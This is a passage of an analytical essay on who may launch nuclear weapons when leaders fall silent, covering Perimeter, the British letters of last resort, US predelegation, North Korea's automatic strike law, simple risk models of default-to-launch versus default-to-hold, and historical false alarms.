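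How much time Perimeter gave Soviet leaders depends on what they would have done without it. If they had previously relied on launch on warning, as Beudot says, the benefit was large. Podvig, whose account draws on Soviet documents and interviews, says planners had considered that policy and rejected it. If he is right, Perimeter mainly made an existing plan to wait easier to carry out. The benefit could also have been large if Surikov was right about striking first, because leaders who trusted their ability to retaliate would have had less reason to do so.

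Russia has not ruled out launch on warning, even though it has Perimeter. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that these statements do not prove Russia prefers to launch on warning, and that it may have included them to keep attackers uncertain.

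### The secrecy objection

Critics can argue that secrecy weakened Perimeter as a deterrent, because an enemy who did not know about the backup might still believe that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails to prevent a war for much the same reason, since the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. The Americans did watch Perimeter's 1984 test, but by Blair's account it looked unremarkable.

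At least one Soviet official, Belyakov, saw the problem. His proposal for a fully automated system included, in brackets, the words "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig presumes that the warning would have discouraged a decapitating strike. But the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to the United States. Podvig doubts that an explanation would have worked, since Americans had been sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

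The objection to Perimeter's secrecy is much stronger if the system was meant to deter an attack than if it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, because a leader who trusts the backup can wait whether or not the enemy knows about it. Beudot similarly argues that the system gave the leadership a confidence in its ability to respond that it had never had before. Secrecy therefore made Perimeter less of a deterrent, but the system could still give leaders more time to decide.

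Blair described Perimeter in *The New York Times* in 1993, and Karakayev confirmed its existence in 2011, which gave potential attackers official grounds to take it into account. They still do not know what would set it off or whether a person could stop it.

### Perimeter today

Karakayev's statement is the clearest official confirmation that Perimeter outlived the Soviet Union. In 2019, Ryabikhin described it as a duplicate command system for all of Russia's nuclear forces, able to launch missiles from silos and submarines if the regular systems were destroyed. Russia has also been modernising those regular systems. A new generation, with its first parts due after 2016, would send orders directly to missile launchers. Perimeter would then no longer be unusual in bypassing the chain of command, but it could still matter if an attack destroyed the regular links.

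In February 2025, Podvig wrote that Russia's procedures might differ in some respects from the Soviet ones, but their basic operation had probably stayed the same. He infers this from the fact that the main reasons for the Soviet design still apply, not from direct evidence of how a Perimeter crew would work today.

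## Orders written in advance for the day commanders fall silent

A government can decide in advance what happens if its leaders are killed or cut off, without building a machine like Perimeter. It can write orders that take effect in that event, or pass a law that lets someone else order a launch. People have to carry out such a default, but it can lead to a nuclear strike as surely as an automated system can.

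### The British letters of last resort

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol, and only the prime minister can order a launch. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019) describes how Britain prepares for an attack that destroys both the government and its means of sending orders. Gower, a retired rear admiral, commanded two submarines and later oversaw policy on nuclear command at the Ministry of Defence. Soon after taking office, each prime minister hears the options from Cabinet Office staff and writes each submarine's commander a letter with final instructions for that case. Forces News reports that the letters are identical and handwritten, and that each is kept in a safe inside another safe.

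Gower writes only that a commander must complete a long and exhaustive process before opening the letter. More detail comes from a declassified briefing of the 1980s, written for a possible new prime minister. A post on a British defence blog, Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), quotes it at length. The briefing sets out these steps:

1. The commander finds signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or hears no naval broadcasts of any kind for four hours.
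2. The commander opens a sealed envelope of instructions from the head of the fleet.
3. Those instructions set out the circumstances in which the commander may open a second envelope.
4. If those circumstances apply, the commander opens the second envelope, which contains the prime minister's orders.

Four hours of silence could therefore start the process but not complete it. A transmitter fault could have led a commander to open the first envelope, and the commander would then have had to rely on the fleet's instructions to tell a fault from a catastrophe. The commander could not easily ask anyone, because a missile submarine on patrol keeps radio silence. Gower writes that it would break that silence only if it could no longer do its main job.

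In a popular story, the commander checks whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The briefing confirms only a test of the navy's own broadcasts. Gower does not mention the Radio 4 check, though it could be one of the later steps, which remain secret. The briefing is limited as evidence because the blog gives no file number for it and the rules in it applied to Polaris, the missile Britain used before Trident.

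Nobody outside government has confirmed the options either. UK Defence Journal traces the usual list of four to *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary made with the Cabinet Office's cooperation. Forces News gives a similar list but qualifies it with "as far as we know". The commanders' silence would have a different effect under each option.

| Reported instruction | Effect of silence |
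|---|---|
| Retaliate | The crew launches |
| Do not retaliate | Nothing is fired |
| Use your own judgement | Authority passes to the commander |
| Join American or Australian command | Authority passes to an ally |

In July 2026, the newsletter writer tompashby asked the Ministry of Defence for documents showing whether the reported options were real (*Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). The request used a list from *The Guardian* that differs slightly from the one above because it has no order to hold fire. The ministry replied that it held no such documents and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters.

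Britain's default therefore depends on one person's private decision, and it can change with each new prime minister. Outsiders cannot work it out from past letters, because officials destroy them unopened when a prime minister leaves office. According to the Prindle Institute, James Callaghan, in office from 1976 to 1979, is the only former prime minister who has spoken about the choice. He reluctantly favoured retaliation as a last resort.

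Gower argues that this secrecy helps deterrence, because an enemy can never rule out that the letter contains an order to retaliate. If Gower is right, a prime minister can order the submarines to hold fire without weakening the deterrent, as long as nobody finds out.

The letters create a risk of unauthorized launch even if nobody ever opens them. A commander must still be able to fire when no government is left to supply a code, so British submarines have no permissive action links and sail with everything they need to launch. Two officers other than the commander must check an ordinary launch order, but the lack of a code from shore would not physically stop a crew that agreed to act without an order.

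### Why bombers and submarines had different rules

Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters matter less than their fame suggests, because so many other people would have to die first. In the 1980s, two ministers could act as "nuclear deputies" if the prime minister could not be reached. Britain also planned to disperse groups of ministers and officials around the country, each able to serve as a small central government. If London and the deputies were gone, the senior surviving minister would control the Polaris submarines. The letters covered only an attack that killed all of these people, such as a complete surprise in peacetime, which British intelligence had considered unlikely since the 1960s.

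According to the briefing, Britain still had reason to plan for that case, because the deterrent would no longer be credible in all circumstances if the Soviet Union learned that Britain had not done so.

In the Royal Air Force, the head of Strike Command, which ran the bombers, could order retaliation without further approval if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and officers could not reach anyone with political authority. The head of the fleet had no such power. Bombers had to take off to survive an attack and would then run short of fuel, so someone had to decide within hours, while a hidden submarine could wait.

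This reasoning applies beyond Britain. The longer a weapon can survive without orders, the longer its owner can wait before treating silence as permanent, and the more time people have to find out whether a fault caused the silence.

### American orders for a missing president

American presidents dealt with the same problem mainly through predelegation. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence that U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) announced the first declassified documents proving that they had done so. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) gives the history. Commanders had advance authority to use nuclear air defence weapons from 1956. Eisenhower asked for wider instructions in 1957 and approved them in 1959, and Kennedy kept them in force. Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964,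 understanding it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

By then the instructions had the code name Furtherance. Notes from a briefing that month show that planners expected a commander who could not reach the president to turn to the vice president, and then to the secretary of defense. But the country had no vice president in 1964, and the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. The plan could therefore have given control of nuclear weapons to someone other than the new president.

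*Notes of the President's Meeting* (14 October 1968), a single page of minutes, gives the clearest account of what Furtherance required. Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, told Johnson that the instructions were meant to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. If the president was dead or missing, an attack by either the Soviet Union or China, even a small or accidental one, would have triggered the full response against both. The plan also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

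Clifford recommended three changes:

- Commanders could strike one country and not the other, and could limit the response.
- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
- They would receive two documents, the second of which summarised American nuclear agreements with other countries.

Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the changes essential and said of the old instructions, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day. The senior commanders were briefed on 4 November, but censors have removed the date the new instructions took effect.

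Burr's summary calls the original response "automatic", while the main text calls it "nearly automatic". The minutes contain neither word and leave unclear whether a commander could have held back. Clifford spoke of "authority to release nuclear weapons", which would have allowed it, but he also said that a full response "was ordered". The instructions might settle this, but the government has released only heavily censored copies. Either way, Johnson's change gave the commander more freedom to choose a smaller attack.

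The first unified American plan for nuclear war, drawn up in 1960, gave even a living president little choice because it combined all targets in the Soviet bloc and China into one massive attack. The head of the Marine Corps objected that this was unfair to China if it had done nothing. A later version let the president spare individual countries, but Burr infers that Furtherance contained no explicit option to spare China. Before the 1968 change, then, a commander acting for a dead president apparently had cruder options than the president would have had, because nobody had updated the emergency orders to match the main plan.

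Burr cannot say why the correction came only in the last months of Johnson's presidency, or what the advisers meant by a "limited response". One likely reason for the change is that the Soviet Union had by then built a large retaliatory force, so an all-out strike on the wrong country or over an accident would have invited an all-out reply.

The new instructions also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander fell silent. This applied to the four commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities. The president's death could therefore have led to several successive transfers of authority. Available records do not show whether Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, kept the arrangement.

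### North Korea's automatic strike law

In September 2022, North Korea passed a law that openly makes launch the default if an attack by hostile forces endangers the system that commands its nuclear weapons. In that case, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning that killing the leadership would not disable the arsenal.

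The trigger is much broader than Perimeter's, because the clause does not require nuclear explosions, a loss of contact with the leader, or the leader's death. A conventional strike on a headquarters could meet the condition, and on a broad reading, an attack on communications could too. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, which covers the 2022 law and its 2013 predecessor, concludes that the new clauses greatly increase the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. This judgement about the wording is reasonable, because someone would have to decide during an attack whether the command system was "in danger".

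The law also gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear decisions. Read literally, this conflicts with the provision for an automatic strike, which needs no decision from Kim at that moment. The two provisions are consistent only if Kim has made the decision in advance.

### What changed in 2026

North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in September 2023, as DW reported in *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). It amended the constitution again on 23 March 2026, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026). South Korea released a text in May, and in November Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026) reported that North Korea had published the full text itself.

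Article 89 of North Korea's constitution now gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, a post Kim holds. It also gives him the option of transferring authority. In the translation printed in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), the chairman "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation.

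Article 89 of the constitution permits delegation and contains no automatic strike, but some news reports confused it with the 2022 nuclear policy law. Bulin's headline, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, places the strike in the constitution, although the report itself attributes the wording to the law. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* refers to a "revised" Article 3 of that law, but the passage it quotes is almost the same as the 2022 text.

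Analysts disagree about how much the article changed. The Institute for the Study of War says that North Korea adopted a new model and mentioned delegation in nuclear command for the first time. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that nothing changed in practice, because plans for passing on launch authority had most likely existed for years. 38 North has the stronger case, because the 2022 law's plan for striking back when Kim's command is in danger already needed someone else to carry it out. The law therefore implied some delegation even if it did not use the word.

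The reasons for the change are also uncertain. South Korea has openly planned precision strikes on the North's leaders and missile launchers, and North Korea has been spreading its weapons across mobile launchers that could lose contact in a war. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told The News that "Iran was the wake-up call", referring to the American and Israeli attacks of 28 February 2026 that killed much of Iran's leadership. The attacks came less than a month before the amendment and might explain its timing, but they don't explain a clause that North Korea had adopted more than three years earlier.

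None of these analyses identifies a North Korean machine that would carry out the strike. "Automatically" could mean that sensors would trigger the launch, or that officers must obey a standing order without asking Kim. Article 89 fits the standing order better, because a machine would not need delegated authority. But the order might never reach many officers. APLN expects the command organisation's role to remain nominal, and the Institute for the Study of War says it is unclear whether Kim would actually delegate. A ruler who fears disloyal generals has a strong reason to announce delegation but delay it as long as possible.

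### The leader as a safety catch

If Kim does delegate, it will probably be during a crisis. Paul Bracken, an American political scientist, argued in the 1980s that crises push nuclear forces in general toward delegation. In peacetime, the authority to use the weapons stays at the top. As forces go on alert, commanders lower down gain the means to fire and conditional permission to do so, because an attack could cut them off at any moment. Bracken compared the president at the height of a crisis to a safety catch more than a trigger, because many people may by then be able to start a nuclear strike and the president's main task is to restrain them.

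In peacetime, the weapons stay unfired if the president falls silent, because launching them requires the president's order. During an alert, commanders may already have the authority they need to launch, and if the president falls silent then, nobody is left to stop them. The same force can therefore be default-to-hold in peacetime and lean towards launch in a crisis.

Several documented arrangements fit this pattern. In Britain, the first nuclear deputy would have taken up a post in Whitehall only when tensions were rising, and the second would have moved to the naval headquarters at Northwood on the prime minister's instructions. In 1964, Johnson approved the release of American nuclear air defence weapons to Canadian forces, but the release could take place only after a surprise attack or at Defcon 1, the alert level for war. Perimeter also stays inactive until leaders activate it.

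Gower writes that British missiles normally have no targets and are at several days' notice to fire, but the prime minister can secretly order a submarine to shorten that time. A commander who opened the letter during a crisis might therefore carry out an order to retaliate much faster than one who opened it after a surprise attack in peacetime.

Bracken's image rests on an assumption about who most wants to fire. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, explains that early American planners expected the military to be more ready than civilians to use nuclear weapons. Wellerstein thinks they were probably right, at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more warlike advice from the military. American officers now seem much less eager to Wellerstein, and recent debate has been about whether they could restrain a reckless president.

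Whether spreading authority pushes a force towards launch depends on what the substitutes may decide. A British deputy who survived an attack could decide against retaliation, and the submarine commander would then not need to open the letter. The 1968 change to Furtherance left authority with the same commanders but allowed them to do less damage with it.

A government could also deliberately build the shift into its rules. A common proposal would require two leaders to agree before a launch, but an enemy might then block retaliation by killing one of them. Wellerstein suggests that such a rule could let one leader decide alone in circumstances defined in advance. That would make a rash launch harder in peacetime, but the need for a second leader's agreement would disappear when an attack seemed to have begun.

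## How the default turns an operator's failure into war or restraint

A simple probability model shows how much the default changes the chance of a false launch or a missed response. It needs separate decision trees for a false alarm and a real attack, because officers are harder to reach during a nuclear strike.

### One tree for each kind of alarm

Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm. Let a0 be the chance that a human with the power to decide can be reached in time. If reached, that person orders fire with probability e under default-to-hold and vetoes the response with probability v under default-to-launch.

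In a real attack, let a1 be the chance that someone is reachable. That person orders a response with probability c under default-to-hold, and wrongly vetoes the automatic response with probability w under default-to-launch.

```
FALSE ALARM
  human reachable (a0)
      hold:    orders fire (e) ......... false launch
               gives no order .......... nothing fired
      launch:  vetoes (v) .............. nothing fired
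               does not veto ........... false launch
  nobody reachable (1 - a0)
      hold ............................. nothing fired
      launch ........................... false launch

REAL ATTACK
  human reachable (a1)
      hold:    orders a response (c) ... response
               gives no order .......... missed response
      launch:  wrongly vetoes (w) ...... missed response
               does not veto ........... response
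  nobody reachable (1 - a1)
      hold ............................. missed response
      launch ........................... response
```

After a false alarm, a default-to-hold system launches only if someone can be reached and wrongly approves the launch. A default-to-launch system launches unless someone successfully vetoes it, so a dead telephone or an officer who cannot decide is enough to cause a false launch.

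The values a0 = 0.95, e = 0.02, v = 0.9, a1 = 0.5, c = 0.9 and w = 0.05 are invented, since nobody has measured these probabilities. The model also leaves out missiles that fail to work.

| Error | Default-to-hold | Default-to-launch |
|---|---|---|
| False launch, per false alarm | a0·e = 1.9% | 1 − a0·v = 14.5% |
| Missed response, per real attack | 1 − a1·c = 55% | a1·w = 2.5% |

False alarms recur, so their risk accumulates. If each has a chance f of causing a false launch, the chance of at least one false launch in n alarms is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Over ten false alarms, this chance is about 17% under default-to-hold and 79% under default-to-launch. The calculation assumes the alarms are independent and nobody fixes the system after a near miss.

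### When default-to-launch is the better choice

To choose between the defaults, a designer also needs the chance p that an alarm is real, the cost F of a false launch and the cost M of a missed response. Default-to-launch has the lower expected cost if the missed responses it prevents outweigh the false launches it adds:

p · M · [(1 − a1·c) − a1·w] > (1 − p) · F · [(1 − a0·v) − a0·e]

Rearranging gives

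p/(1 − p) × M/F > [1 − a0(v + e)] / [1 − a1(c + w)]

With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is 0.126/0.525, or 0.24. So default-to-launch is better only if the odds that the alarm is real, multiplied by M/F, the harm of a missed response relative to that of a false launch, exceed about 0.24. If the two errors are equally harmful, the alarm needs at least a 19% chance of being real. If a false launch is ten times as harmful, the alarm needs about a 71% chance. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, a missed response must be about 240 times as harmful as a false launch. The harm of a missed response is disputed, because retaliation cannot undo the attack.

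American records suggest that p was very small in the early stages of warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts the conferences that command posts held in 1979 and the first half of 1980 to assess alarms, none of which was an attack. The posts held 147 missile display conferences, the lowest formal level, about possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, which bring in more senior officers, and no missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

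The stage at which the default applies therefore matters a great deal. At those rates, ten false alarms would reach a default placed after the display conference in little more than a month, but would take almost four years to reach one placed after the threat assessment conference.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most to the choice:

| Change | Main effect | New threshold |
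|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.24 |
| v falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | False launch under default-to-launch rises to 52.5% | 0.96 |
| a0 falls from 0.95 to 0.5 | False launch under default-to-launch rises to 55% | 1.03 |
| a1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | Missed response under default-to-hold falls to 19% | 0.87 |
| a1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | Missed response under default-to-hold rises to 91% | 0.14 |
| c falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | Missed response under default-to-hold rises to 70% | 0.19 |
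| e falls from 0.02 to 0.002 | False launch under default-to-hold falls to 0.19% | 0.27 |

The choice between default-to-launch and default-to-hold depends mainly on whether operators can be reached and whether they veto false alarms in time. Training operators better not to order fire by mistake makes default-to-hold much safer but barely changes the point at which one design becomes preferable to the other. The case for default-to-launch is strongest for a force whose commanders are easy to reach in peacetime and almost certain to die in an attack.

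Having a reachable operator does not always prevent a false launch, however. Default-to-launch adds 12.6 percentage points to the chance of a false launch, and only 5 of those points come from cases in which nobody is reachable. The other 7.6 come from cases in which people at their posts would not have ordered a launch but also fail to stop one. How often that happens depends on how much time they have and how much they trust the machine.

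### Requiring more than one sign of attack

A designer can reduce false launches by requiring several signs of attack at once, as Perimeter does with explosions and dead communication links. Suppose each sign has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing during a false alarm. If the two are independent, both appear in 1 false alarm in 10,000. Even with no veto, a default-to-launch system with this rule would cause a false launch in 0.01% of false alarms, compared with 1.9% for a default-to-hold system without the rule.

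A veto would add little protection here, because dead links would also stop the leadership from sending it. The extra conditions make missed responses more likely. If the sensors and link monitors recognised only 80% of real attacks that silenced the leadership, the other 20% would go unanswered.

As with Minuteman's two launch votes, multiplying the probabilities understates the risk if one event can produce both signs. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, a nuclear accident near a command bunker could set off the explosion sensors and cut the cables. If such an event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring during a false alarm, the combined risk would be about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure for independent faults.

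Extra sensors do not always help. Hayes's lecture slides *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2018) summarise Carter's warning that a weakness shared among sensors could defeat the whole system. Carter also thought that too many sensors could make both kinds of error more likely by adding complexity and contradictory readings. Conflicting data were already normal in the American warning system.

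The slides also recount a false alarm from the Cuban missile crisis, drawing on the work of the political scientist Scott Sagan. On 28 October 1962, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, ran a software test that simulated a missile launch from Cuba just as a Soviet satellite came into view. The station's operators reported an attack. Other radars that could have checked the report were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect the satellite. The alarm ended when no explosion followed at the predicted impact point in Florida. A rule that required an explosion before any launch would have prevented a launch here, because the fault at the radar station could not cause an explosion.

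States may also relax such rules when they are most afraid. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler assume that the United States and Russia would want evidence from both satellites and radar in calm times but would act on either one in a crisis. They acknowledge that outsiders disagree about the two countries' actual policies.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

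American missile warning already required two kinds of evidence. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars tracked the missile itself. This check did not prevent the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 because the faults were further downstream, in equipment at the North American air defence headquarters (NORAD) that passed information to other command posts.

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow passed from a test into NORAD's live display. The false attack also appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, so it did not look like a local fault. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to the White House. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, while its radars detected none. Officers elsewhere noticed such contradictions within a minute because they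 also received data directly from sensors. Brown wrote that they conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD made its own assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared.

Under the default-to-hold rule in force, no missile would have launched if these officers had stayed silent or delayed. Under a default-to-launch rule with a five-minute veto window, an officer who waited for the official assessment would have been too late, but one who acted on the first contradictions could have vetoed in time. The timings come from records, but how officers would have behaved during a countdown is conjecture.

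The outcome could have been worse if only the president had held the veto. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later defence secretary, as writing that Brzezinski was one minute from calling President Carter when he learned the alarm was false. Gates's account is second-hand, and NORAD officers said they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start. But nobody held a missile attack conference, so a default that depended on the president's answer would have needed a much faster way to reach Carter.

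Another alarm, on 3 October 1979, shows why the model separates reaching someone from getting a useful decision. A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon reached William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. Odom later wrote that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

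A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the June 1980 alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to Hart and Goldwater, at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles on their way, then more 18 seconds later. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. NORAD's officers could not see the false numbers because they had no display of what their own equipment was sending.

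Bomber crews started their engines and then shut them down. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the numbers were erratic, the sensors showed no missiles, and different posts saw different attacks. If nobody at NORAD had answered the telephone, Strategic Air Command would still have had direct sensor data but would have lost a quick way to check the alarm. The unanswered call would not have triggered a launch under default-to-hold, but under default-to-launch it would have used up part of the veto window.

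One automatic reaction did continue after people knew the alarm was false. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its preparations were already under way.

The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command then changed its default, which had been too easy to trigger. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but under most conditions would now first compare NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors.

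Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. The GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements could be true, since starting a bomber's engines is a premature reaction but many steps short of an attack. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* also concludes that none of the Cold War's false alarms posed a large danger of accidental war.

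Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same faults might have led to more dangerous reactions during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. That is conjecture, but it is a reason to doubt estimates of e or v for a crisis that are based on alarms in calm periods. The senators worried instead that staff busy tracing false data might mishandle a real attack. In the model, this would lower c and make missed responses more likely under default-to-hold.

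### Petrov's alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked its warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. This explanation fits the positions of the satellite and the sun, but the clouds are a guess.

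The system eventually reported five launches. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles and, by this account, took no action. A reprint of the article, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), adds details from a newspaper interview with Petrov. He decided in less than five minutes, largely by guessing, and drew on his knowledge of the system's flaws. An alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff.

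Petrov's silence alone would therefore neither have kept the alarm from senior officers nor launched a missile. It is less certain what those officers would have done. Forden and colleagues call the launch arrangements of the time unclear. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union had rejected launch on warning, the alarm could at most have led to the preliminary command, and without explosions no retaliation would have followed. The popular claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war goes beyond this evidence.

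If a default-to-launch rule had applied directly after the satellite warning, doing nothing would have caused a launch on a false alarm. An officer in Petrov's position who doubted the warning would have had to veto the launch before time ran out. Petrov's record does not show whether someone relying on a guess would have done so.

### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

An inadvertent nuclear war starts when a state wrongly believes it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a disaster, to estimate the yearly probability of such a war between the United States and Russia. They assumed in their main case that leaders could believe a false alarm at any time, and in their "Safe Calm" case that leaders could do so only during a crisis.

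Other studies have estimated different risks. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD data to estimate how often a severe false alarm would occur during a long crisis if both sides were ready to launch on warning. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) estimated the chance of nuclear war by any of three routes, which also included crises and conventional wars that escalate.

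| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, main case | Launch in response to a false alarm, per year | Median 0.9%, mean 2%; 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, Safe Calm | The same, but only during crises | Median 0.3%, mean 1%; 90% range 0.001% to 5% |
| Wallace and colleagues | False alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, per long crisis | About 50% |
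| Lundgren | Nuclear war by any of three routes, over 66 years | More than 50% |

These figures are not directly comparable. Lundgren's would average about 1% a year, close to the main estimate by Barrett and colleagues, but Lundgren's covers more routes to war. The main estimate is also very uncertain. Over 40 years, its 90% range would run from less than a 1% chance of war to about 95%.

The range is so wide because there is little data on the most important inputs. Barrett and colleagues took the frequency of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russian systems worked in much the same way. Their most likely rate of crises, one in 50 years, came from counting only the Cuban missile crisis.

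The chance that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm, the model's closest equivalent to e, is even harder to estimate because no such launch has ever happened. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the absence of launches. After n cases without a launch, this method gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). That is 50% with no cases and about 8% with ten, so the starting assumption largely determines the answer when there are so few cases.

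They used the same method to estimate the chance that an alarm would reach the highest level. Fewer false alarms meant less evidence that staff would catch them, so the model raised its estimate of this chance for each alarm. This partly cancelled the benefit of having fewer alarms. The authors advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

If both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate in the main case would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The direction of this change is more credible than its size, because longer missile flight times would give staff more time to check an alarm and find the error.

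None of these estimates compares the two defaults. Barrett and colleagues assume that leaders decide whether to launch, so their figures apply to a default-to-hold design. A default-to-launch version would have to replace the chance that leaders wrongly order a launch with the chance that nobody vetoes one in time. In the invented example, that change makes each false alarm almost eight times as likely to end in a launch.

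## How long a veto window must be

Under default-to-launch, someone who doubts a false alarm can prevent a launch only if their veto reaches the weapon before the window closes. The window has to be long enough for six steps:

1. The alert reaches a person with the power to veto.
2. That person notices it.
3. They understand what it reports.
4. They check it against another source.
5. They decide.
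6. The veto reaches the weapon and takes effect.

The first step, reaching the right people, can fail even at the top of a government. Blair (2018) wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that exercises and real missile launches over the previous decade had triggered emergency conferences between the president and senior advisers, but the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined.

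Sending out a correction can also be slow. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and warned the public of an incoming missile, though the armed forces had detected none. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reports that the agency took 38 minutes to correct the warning by text message. No weapon depended on that message, but a veto delayed by 38 minutes would have come after a missile from the other side of the world had landed.

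### A simple model of the window

Some of these steps take about the same time whoever is on duty, while others depend on the person and the alarm. A simple model treats the first kind as a fixed delay d and the second as a random time with an average of τ. Suppose the random part follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next second stays the same however long the person has already taken. The chance that a veto arrives within a window of length W is then

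1 − e^(−(W − d)/τ)

if W is longer than d, and zero otherwise. The table uses invented values of 20 seconds for d and 60 seconds for τ.

| Window | Veto arrives in time | Same, if one person in ten believes the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15% | 14% |
| 120 seconds | 81% | 73% |
| 300 seconds | 99% | 89% |

A veto window shorter than the fixed delay is useless. Beyond that point, every extra 42 seconds halves the remaining chance that someone willing to veto runs out of time, so the first two minutes help far more than the next three. Extra time doesn't help when people believe the alarm. If one in ten would never veto the response for that reason, no window can raise v, the chance of a successful veto in the earlier decision tree, above 90%.

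The model is only an illustration. Real decision times are probably not exponential, since hardly anyone can check an alarm in the first second. Stress may slow people down, or a visible clock may rush them. The model also doesn't account for evidence against an alarm that may take several minutes to arrive. In November 1979, American officers took up to six minutes to conclude that an alarm was false. If someone refuses to veto until a six-minute check is complete, a five-minute window gives them no chance to veto, rather than the 99% chance the model predicts.

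### The launch-on-warning timeline

An American president who wanted to launch on warning would face a similar deadline. Blair gives times for the main steps, and in the most hurried case they add up as follows.

| Step | Time taken | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor reports arrive | | 0:00 |
| Warning crews judge whether North America is under attack | 3 minutes | 3:00 |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 30 seconds | 3:30 |
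| The president decides | 6 minutes | 9:30 |
| The Pentagon sends the order and the silo missiles leave | Under 5 minutes | Before 14:30 |
| Missiles from a nearby submarine land | | About 15:00 |

The total leaves almost no time to find the president and connect the call. On this schedule, the president may also have to decide just before a second kind of sensor can confirm the attack. According to Knight-Boyle, satellites detect a launch almost at once, but ground radars pick up a long-range missile only about ten minutes into its flight.

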